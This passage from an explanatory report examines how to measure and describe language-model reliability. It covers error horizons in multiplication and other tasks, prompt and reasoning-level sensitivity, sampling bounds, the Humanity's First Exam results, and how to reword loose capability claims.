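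| Task | Horizon | Problem it failed | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Odd or even number of 1s | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Balanced brackets | 10 | A string of 11 brackets | Not balanced | Balanced |
| Graph colouring | 4 | A graph with five points | 2 | 3 |

The bracket mistake is strange because every opening bracket needs a closing one, so no string of 11 brackets can balance. In graph colouring, the model has to find the fewest colours needed so that no two joined points share a colour. The graph it failed joins point 1 to points 2, 4 and 5, and point 2 to point 3. It needs only two colours, one for points 1 and 3 and another for points 2, 4 and 5.

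Each horizon comes with a failed problem that anyone can rerun. Readers can also catch marking errors by checking whether the answer was really wrong.

The four horizons are not comparable. The multiplication horizon covers 15,876 problems, while the one for odd and even covers only 30 strings. As Sato argues, a horizon, unlike accuracy, does not let the tester choose a convenient range, but the tester still chooses how to measure size. If Sato had measured products by their number of digits, GPT-5.2's multiplication horizon would have been 2.

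### Equal averages and different horizons

Sato also tested the Qwen 2.5 models on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 and measured each model's horizon with five differently worded prompts.

| Model | Correct up to 99 × 99 (percent) | Mistakes | Horizon, main prompt | Range over five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.9 | 2,360 | 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 79.3 | 2,032 | 15 | 9 to 15 |
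| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.2 | 668 | 22 | 21 to 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 97.1 | 287 | 26 | 26 to 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 98.6 | 140 | 33 | 33 to 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.6 | 141 | 42 | 40 to 45 |

The two largest models have the same accuracy, but the 32B model has a horizon of 33 and the 72B model has a horizon of 42. The horizon depends only on where the first mistake falls, so two models can make equally many mistakes and still have different horizons. Beyond its horizon, the 72B model got 1.8 percent of the remaining products wrong, compared with 1.6 percent for the 32B model beyond its own. Someone whose numbers stay below 40 has a reason to prefer the 72B model, but the two are equally accurate on numbers spread evenly up to 99.

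If a model with accuracy a made its mistakes at random, then

chance of no mistake up to size n = a^(n²)

For a = 0.986, this chance is one half at n = 7 and roughly one in five million at n = 33. So both models' mistakes must cluster among the larger numbers.

Sato also argues that a rising horizon suggests larger models increasingly calculate by rule, because a model that relied on memorized products would have gaps in random places, which would keep its horizon low. Two other findings seem to support this. The correlation between how often a product appears in a large collection of web text and whether the model gets it right fell from 0.27 in the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.04 in the largest. The share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58 to 90 percent. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, gave 34 × 29 as 1,006 instead of 986, which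 looks like a slip in carrying.

Both findings are weaker than they look. When hardly any answers are wrong, nothing can correlate strongly with being right. The highest possible correlation is about √(3 × share right × share wrong), which is 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest, so part of the fall in correlation comes from the largest model making so few errors. A model could also be off by multiples of ten without doing long multiplication if it estimated the size of a product and worked out the last digit separately, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with sums.

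Claims about error patterns need a baseline. Bolton and colleagues found that 89.8 percent of the wrong digits in the ones column had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even). That was only modestly higher than the rate they calculated would result from the model's tendency to produce certain digits more often.

### How far to trust a horizon

A single mistake determines the horizon. If 127 × 82 was GPT-5.2's only mistake among the products involving 127, its accuracy up to that size was 99.99 percent. A slightly altered model that got one product of size 10 wrong would have a horizon of 9, however it performed on larger numbers. Sato considers this sensitivity an advantage in an alarm, which is reasonable where one wrong figure could cause serious harm, but it is a drawback when comparing models.

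The result also depends on the prompt. When the prompt begins by telling the model it is a calculator, Qwen 2.5 32B has a horizon of 46 and the 72B model has one of 40, which reverses their order. Sato recommends trying several prompts and using the lowest result where safety is at stake. A prompt that wasn't tried could still give a lower result.

The horizon also doesn't measure how a model performs beyond it. GPT-5.2 may get most three-digit products right, as most models do, even though its first mistake comes at 127. Sato's figures don't apply to a chatbot that can call a calculator, since the aim was to measure the model alone.

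Allowing some mistakes is a less fragile way to find a limit. Dai and Fan's counting capacity, for example, requires only that the model is usually right. One mistake hardly changes the measured limit, but a model can make many mistakes below it.

### When there are too many cases to check

Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical. There are nearly 100 million pairs of numbers up to 9,999 to multiply, and each extra digit in a string of 0s and 1s doubles the number of possible strings. Sato's software made the search about ten times faster for small open models, but the number of cases to check grows by much more than a factor of ten as models improve.

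Testers of strong models therefore have to rely on samples. If a model's true error rate is f, the chance that it gets all n randomly chosen problems right is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest error rate still plausible after a perfect score, about 3 ÷ n for large samples. A perfect score on 1,000 multiplication problems suggests an error rate below 0.3 percent.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes rating models as engineers rate online services, by the number of nines in their success rate. Five nines means 99.999 percent, or one failure in 100,000. To support that rating, a model would need to answer about 300,000 test questions without a mistake.

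Models newer than GPT-5.2 can multiply much longer numbers. The web page *LLM Mental Math* reports an informal test of 67 models on seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five tries at each. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

This result does not establish a horizon for these models. With only seven different products, an error rate of up to 35 percent on similar ones is still plausible. Most of the factors are also runs of consecutive digits, and the models may have seen these products in training. The conditions probably differed from Sato's as well. GPT-5.5 fails on five-digit numbers when it has to answer without written working, so it could almost certainly write out its working here.

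### Humanity's First Exam

A model can also give a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

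The average scores of the five best of 18 models depended heavily on what counted as success.

| What the model had to do | Five best models (percent) |
|---|---|
| Answer correctly on a single try | 96 to 98 |
| Succeed at least once in four tries | 100 |
| Answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5 to 92.4, average 85.8 |

The perfect score in the second row means that the best models can answer these questions but sometimes fail to, so a user who sees one wrong answer should not conclude that the model lacks the ability. This makes little difference to someone who gets only one answer and cannot check it.

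Requiring a model to answer each question correctly several times in a row lowers its score more if its mistakes fall on different questions each time. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of being right on each try will get four tries in a row right only 89 percent of the time. If a model instead always fails the same 3 percent of questions, its score stays at 97 percent however many times the questions are repeated.

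Humanity's First Exam provides little evidence about arithmetic, because only 12 of its 544 questions are basic calculations. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31 percent of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23 percent from miscounting objects. The exam is therefore good evidence that current models still miscount objects in pictures, but weak evidence about counting in text.

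Its scores also make models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues looked for failures that people would find shocking, and they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong in four tries. Selecting questions this way may also lower those five models' scores more than other models' scores.

News reports can easily leave out these details. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, concludes that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. But the 7.6 percent it missed is a share of whole families of questions over repeated tries, and the researchers had picked the questions because some model failed them.

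### What a claim has to state

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) argues that collecting examples of success and failure does little to settle what a model can do. The study instead drew inputs from a well-defined population, such as all pairs of numbers with a given number of digits, and collected about 37,000 answers from GPT-4. The "fixed-effect fallacy" in its subtitle is the mistake of assuming that the wording and examples used in a test represent all others.

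Eight conditions can change a result enough to reverse the conclusion, so a sound claim has to state them.

| Condition | A case where it matters |
|---|---|
| Task | GPT-5.2's mistake on 11000 was about odd and even, which is a different question from how many 1s there are. |
| Model version | With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 could count about 600 repeated letters, and Opus 4.7 only 158. |
| Prompt | Qwen 2.5 14B has a multiplication horizon of 26 with one wording and 43 with another. |
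| Reasoning allowed | GPT-5 got 14 percent of a set of long products right with minimal reasoning and 98 percent with the maximum. |
| Tools | A calculator makes the multiplication exact, but the model can still enter the wrong expression. |
| Number of tries | On word problems with very large numbers, Gemma 2 2B used a correct method for 59 of 100 problems in one try, and for 94 at least once in 48 tries. |
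| Range of sizes | GPT-5.2 got every product of two-digit numbers right, but only a third of a sample of four-digit ones. |
| Average or worst case | An average of 99 percent is excellent in an exam, but means about two wrong figures in a report with 200 calculations. |

For word problems, a ninth is whether the score separates choosing the calculation from carrying it out.

The same model can be run with different amounts of reasoning. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* lists five reasoning levels for GPT-5.2, from none to extra high. In *Low logical reasoning performance of GPT-5.2 at medium and high reasoning effort*, a user of OpenAI's forum compares several of these levels on logic puzzles about family relationships. The user reports that GPT-5.2 matched the older GPT-5.1 when set to extra high, but at medium and high it did worse than GPT-5.1 at medium. This is one person's test on one kind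 of puzzle, so it is weak evidence about which model reasons better. It does show that "GPT-5.2 is better at logic than GPT-5.1" is too vague to check without the reasoning level used for each model.

The effect of reasoning also depends on problem size. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models can follow chains of links such as A → B → C, in problems with 2 to 144 items. Models without reasoning became unreliable on long chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode and GPT-5-mini made mistakes on about 1 percent of problems even at the largest size. A test with only the shortest chains would have missed most of that difference.

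The same study reports the highest error rate under any of its settings. This is a useful compromise between an average and a horizon, because it reveals poor performance in one setting without letting a single error decide the result.

Varying the prompt takes less work than an exhaustive search. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, a test with 27 wordings of each of its 401 questions. Reporting the average and the lowest score over such wordings gives readers a fair idea of how much the prompt matters.

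### Three loose claims, reworded

**"It can't count."** This claim omits which model was tested and what it was counting. Ait Hou and colleagues' results on word lists support a more specific claim: "Qwen 2.5 32B, replying at once with a single number and without tools, gave the right length for all 20 lists of ten common words but for only one of 20 lists of eleven. When it wrote out the items first, it was right at least 97 percent of the time on lists of up to 15 items."

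The longer version is less quotable, but a user can act on it by asking the model to list the items before giving the total. It also does not extend to other models, such as the newer Qwen3.5 9B, which made no mistakes on short lists.

A sentence like "It can do maths" cannot cover both arithmetic and proofs, because the tests differ in almost every condition. The evidence on multiplication supports the claim that GPT-5.5 got 98.5 percent of a sample of four-digit products right on one try, after seeing ten solved examples, with no tools and no visible working. Results on the second set of First Proof problems support the separate claim that, in June 2026, the best publicly available system solved six or seven of ten new research problems, according to experts who allowed small, easily fixed flaws.

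The second claim is about a system, since IMProofBench could call on several models. With only ten problems, the result is a rough guide to how the system would do on others. If the system's true success rate were 50 percent, it would have about a 38 percent chance of solving six or more of the ten.

**"It reasons better than mathematicians."** To test this claim, researchers would have to give models and mathematicians the same problems, time and tools, and report which mathematicians took part. The choice of people matters even for easy questions. The human scores for ReliabilityBench come from 189 residents of the United States and Britain aged 19 to 78, and the published data can't be used to compare a model with a particular group of them. The Mathematical Olympiad comes closer to equal conditions, because OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules in 2025, but the contestants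 are school pupils.

The results on open problems support a strong claim of a different kind, that models solved problems no mathematician had solved before. But in October OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6 percent of the problems it tried, so the claim should give both the number solved and the number tried: "In October 2026, OpenAI's model fully solved about 230 of some 4,000 open problems, by the company's own classification, mostly with one agent working from one prompt."
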